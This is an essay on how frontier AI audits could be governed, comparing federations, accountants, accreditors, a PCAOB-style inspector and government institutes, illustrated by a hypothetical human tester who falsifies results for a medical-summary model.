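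The paper recommends level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. It also recommends that every conclusion lapse when its assumptions stop holding. Each report would name the model version and safety settings, and a material change to either would suspend or downgrade the report's conclusions until the auditor had reviewed the system again. Nobody has yet agreed on what counts as material. The hospital would want to know if the developer changed the instructions that govern summaries a week after the audit, but a new button colour shouldn't require another million-dollar audit.

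Levels 1 and 2 protect the reader more against the developer's mistakes than against the auditor's. At level 1, a single organisation does the work and nobody has to repeat it. At level 3, the paper assumes that at least one of several auditors is honest and competent.

The paper therefore proposes an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit modelled on the PCAOB. It would write standards, inspect auditors and withdraw their credentials, and could fine them or refer serious cases for enforcement. It could inspect an auditor by having a second one repeat an audit with the same access. Governments would give final approval to the standards, but the body could pay more than government salaries, which it would need to do to compete with developers for staff.

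Several governments would share power over the board so none could control the body alone. Funding would come from different sources, and many board members would come from outside the AI and auditing industries.

This is the strongest enforcement proposal of the five, and also the hardest to carry out internationally. The PCAOB can bar an audit firm because an American statute gives it that power. A body backed by several governments would need a statute in each country to make its bans binding there. The paper accepts that legislation takes time and suggests that customers, insurers and investors use published reviews of audit quality to apply pressure in the meantime. Some of its contributors work at evaluation organisations that the new body would inspect, including METR and Apollo Research.

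### Testing by government institutes

Governments could also test more models themselves. Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States formed an informal network of AI safety institutes in 2024. In July 2025 all the members except the United States announced a joint test of AI agents. The network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025.

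If this network became the main structure, one institute could test a model and the others could accept the result. Private evaluators would work as contractors and have no developers as clients. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues against relying mainly on governments, because most struggle to hire experts and keep up with new models. It also cites the risk of giving one institution too much power over AI. Britain is a partial exception to the first problem. According to the paper, the British institute has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, but the American one has far fewer resources.

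### One falsified test, five systems

Suppose a tester at a London firm holds a British certificate. A California developer hires the firm to test a model that summarises patient records, which the developer sells to hospitals in Europe. The hospitals will accept at most ten missed allergies per thousand records. The tester runs only 300 records and finds six missed allergies, then invents results for another 700 and reports nine missed allergies in all. Six months later, a Portuguese hospital does its own count and finds twenty per thousand.

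She might face a fraud charge or a lawsuit under any system. What else happens depends on which structure is in place.

**A new federation.** Nobody notices that the evaluator did 300 runs instead of 1,000 until the hospital complains to the British national body. Its investigators ask for the logs, find the shortfall and expel her. The body may have no power over her firm. In the United States she loses any recognition that depended on her British title, but she can still work wherever the law doesn't require a title. Portugal may have no national body to inform.

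Under the accountants' system, quality reviewers would probably never open the file of a tester who works for an accountancy firm, because they only have to check audits of financial statements. After a complaint, the British institute could discipline the partner who signed the report, but the tester may be a computer scientist who belongs to no accountancy body. The PCAOB could not step in, because it oversees audits of listed companies and brokers.

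UKAS, the British accreditor, might catch her when it checks the firm, although it sees only a sample of the work. The international standard for accreditors requires them to start withdrawing approval when they have evidence of fraud by an approved body. The American accreditor ANAB describes its process in *Termination or Withdrawal Due to Fraud, Concealment, False Information, or Intentional Violation*. ANAB suspends the body for at least 30 days before withdrawal, and the body has ten business days to submit evidence refuting the charge. An appeal can dispute only whether ANAB followed its own procedure.

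Accreditors do use their powers to suspend and withdraw accreditation. UKAS's *Sanctions* lists 183 full suspensions and 92 full withdrawals from January 2020 to June 2026. Only 17 of those 275 decisions concerned certification bodies, and most of the rest concerned laboratories and medical services. The list gives no reasons, so it doesn't show how many of the decisions involved dishonesty.

If UKAS withdrew the firm's approval, the withdrawal would largely take effect abroad too, because foreign recognition of the firm's results rests on that approval. But the firm could also have approvals from other accreditors, as BSI has from British, American and Dutch accreditors for its AI certificates, and each would have to withdraw its own. The firm could also dismiss the tester, blame her alone and perhaps keep its approval. Her certifier could cancel her certificate, but she could apply to another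 certifier or work without a certificate.

Inspectors from a PCAOB-style body could select the firm's file for review before any hospital complained and repeat the test on a thousand fresh records, which would almost certainly expose the false result. The body could fine the firm and take away its credential. If the United States were the only country to give the body legal powers, the penalty would cover only audits that American law requires, and the firm could go on testing models for European buyers.

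The institutes concentrate on large-scale dangers, so they would be unlikely to count missing allergies. If one did count them, it would find the true rate whatever the tester had reported, and could tell the other institutes. The European Commission might then act against the developer if the model came under the AI Act. No institute could discipline the tester, who could go on to test other models.

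Only the PCAOB-style body would have a good chance of finding the fraud first, and only the accreditors already have a penalty that applies across borders without three separate decisions. In all five systems, the tester herself could probably find work somewhere.

### How the options compare

| | Legal force | Independence from developers | Speed of revision | Access to secret material | Countries without evaluators |
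|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New federation | None until national laws require its titles | Depends on its code, and developers would still pay | Quick for its own code, slow where countries copy it into law | Whatever contracts allow | Could join once they had a national body |
| Accountants' system | Strong for company audits, weak for AI tests | Detailed rules, but the client pays | Slow, often years | Whatever contracts allow | National bodies in over 140 jurisdictions, but few AI skills |
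| Accreditation chain | Wherever a law requires accreditation | Accreditors check impartiality, but the client pays | Slow, because standards go through ISO | Whatever contracts allow | Could use reports from approved foreign firms |
| PCAOB-style body | Strong in countries that legislate | Good if developers can't choose or pay their auditors | Fairly quick, subject to governments' approval | Could demand files, though other governments might refuse | Little say unless they get board seats |
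| Government institutes | Varies, and often voluntary | Taxpayers pay, but institutes need developers' cooperation | Quick | Best, at least at home | Could use published results |

The accreditors' slowness could matter a lot. IAF and ILAC decided to merge in 2019, and the new organisation began full operations in 2026. The old marks on certificates may not be fully replaced until 2029. An accreditor can still approve a firm to use a test method that changes often, but the rules for approving the firm won't change as quickly.

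Inclusion is harder to judge. Partnership on AI's *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem* notes that assurance tools are emerging largely in advanced economies and asks who is being left out. Smith thinks shared expertise in the AIQI Consortium will help smaller nations. A country with no evaluators may gain more from the right to rely on a foreign report, and to complain when it is wrong, than from a committee seat. Any of the five structures could easily grant that right.

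### Too few customers

All the options that rely on private evaluators face a shortage of clients. If the six companies in the White House Accord each paid the same for an audit, a firm that audited all six and had no other income would get 16.7% of its income from each, above the accountants' 15% limit for their most important audits. Under the looser 30% limit, a firm would need to audit at least four of the six, so only one firm could comply.

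Firms could meet the limits by taking on other work. A big accountancy firm easily earns enough elsewhere, but a specialist tester may not, so a strict limit would favour the firms with the least experience of testing models. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that the limit may need to be higher for AI.

Changing who pays for audits would deal with the problem more directly. The paper mentions insurers, industry levies, customers in high-risk sectors and pools run by regulators, but doesn't recommend one because there is little evidence about most of them. The best evidence is for a pool, which paid the auditors in the Gujarat experiment. A levy of $1 million on each of the six companies would cover one level 2 audit each at the paper's lowest cost estimate. Insurers have a reason to want accurate reports because they pay for accidents, but they might not mind an unfairly harsh report that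 justified a higher premium.

### Insiders and outsiders

The firms that enter a new market first tend to help write its rules. When UKAS took applications for its AI project, it told certifiers that those selected would help shape how it applied accreditation to this work. UKAS could hardly learn what good certification looks like without them, but they may favour rules that require what they already do. A board with a majority from outside the industry would help. Letting newcomers qualify through a practical test, such as finding the known faults in a model, would also help because it would reward skill over years in the business.

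Rules for professionals could also hamper people who aren't selling anything. For example, a graduate student without a licence might discover that a chatbot invents drug doses. If a licensing law defines an audit broadly, as a badly drafted version of the new state laws might, she could break it by publishing her results. Lawmakers can avoid this by requiring a licence only for reports that a law mandates or that depend on confidential access, and letting anyone test public products.

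Developers' terms of service are another obstacle. A company can close a researcher's account for trying to make its model misbehave, which is what a safety test involves. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends "safe harbors", which are legal or contractual promises not to punish people who test in good faith, disclose problems responsibly and don't misuse what they learn. It also recommends letting people without credentials do limited technical jobs on audit teams, and training graduate students and professors to join them. These changes would open the profession to many capable people who have never worked for a developer.

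### Secrets

A British evaluator may not be allowed to see everything in an American model, because export controls can restrict what foreigners learn and some tests for biological or nuclear dangers contain information that no government wants to circulate. None of the five structures can overrule a government that restricts access. China kept American inspectors away from audit files for years, and the United States could do the same to foreign inspectors of its AI companies.

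Evaluators in different countries can sometimes divide the work. Those with a security clearance could run the secret tests in their own country and publish the scope, assurance level and conclusion, while foreign evaluators tested everything else. Foreign readers would then have to trust that country's government, which rivals won't do, though allies may.

Technology may reduce the trust required. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried software that lets an evaluator test a model without seeing its inner workings and without showing the developer the questions. So far they have used it only on small systems that were not in production. Cryptographers are also working on ways for a company to prove a fact about a model without revealing the model, but this still takes too much computing power for large models. For the next few years, the most secret results will probably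 stay within one country or a small group of allies.

### When AI does the testing

AI agents can already write test questions, run them, mark the answers and draft the report. If they do most of an evaluation, the hospital learns less from a certificate showing that a person can do these things by hand. It would need to know which tools the evaluator used, whether anyone had tested them on a model with known faults, and who takes responsibility for the result.

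A federation could adapt its exams to the use of AI in evaluations by asking candidates to find the errors in an evaluation an AI carried out and explain which results they would refuse to sign. Its code could forbid evaluators from grading a developer's model with another model from the same developer, since the two may share blind spots. The risk of shared errors is greater than with human evaluators, because a fault in a popular tool would appear in every report that relied on it. Smith says the AIQI Consortium is examining how AI can be used in assessments.

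Automation also makes it easier to catch cheats. An inspector with a frozen copy of the model and the evaluator's software could rerun the whole test overnight, and would immediately find the London tester's 700 missing runs. This strengthens the case for inspectors more than the case for exams, provided the law gives inspectors the frozen copy.

### Combining them

*Frontier AI Auditing* calls for a system that is "predominantly private in execution but publicly overseen". One way to achieve this would be to make a federation responsible for ethics and competence and have public inspectors enforce the rules. The federation could update its exams and code without waiting for parliaments. The inspectors, funded by a levy, would choose which files to review, repeat tests and decide who may carry out legally required audits.

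In the London case, British inspectors would repeat the test and bar the tester, along with her firm if it was to blame. Under an agreement between the three authorities, the ban would also apply in the United States and the European Union unless one of the authorities reopened the case within, say, 60 days. The federation would withdraw her certificate and require its other members to refuse her a new one. The agreement matters most here, because without it the inspectors' authority would end at the border, as that of the professional bodies does.

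The drawback is that the inspectors and the professional bodies can each wait for the other to act. Disciplinary cases against Australian accountants often followed the regulator's, and a federation working alongside strong inspectors might stop investigating anything difficult. The rules would have to specify which side investigates first. The inspectors could take all cases of falsified results, and the professional bodies could take carelessness, conflicts of interest and out-of-date skills.

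The other structures could fill gaps. Accreditors could approve testing firms, which would give buyers in countries without inspectors some protection. Government institutes could run the secret tests and build the faulty models that examiners and inspectors need. Accountancy firms could examine a developer's controls and hire specialists to test its models.

Developers will probably use that last arrangement first because it needs no new institution. *Frontier AI Auditing* would make the lead auditor responsible for the whole report, including the specialists' work. An accountant would then sign for a test she may not be able to check, and the specialist who ran it could be someone no professional body can discipline.
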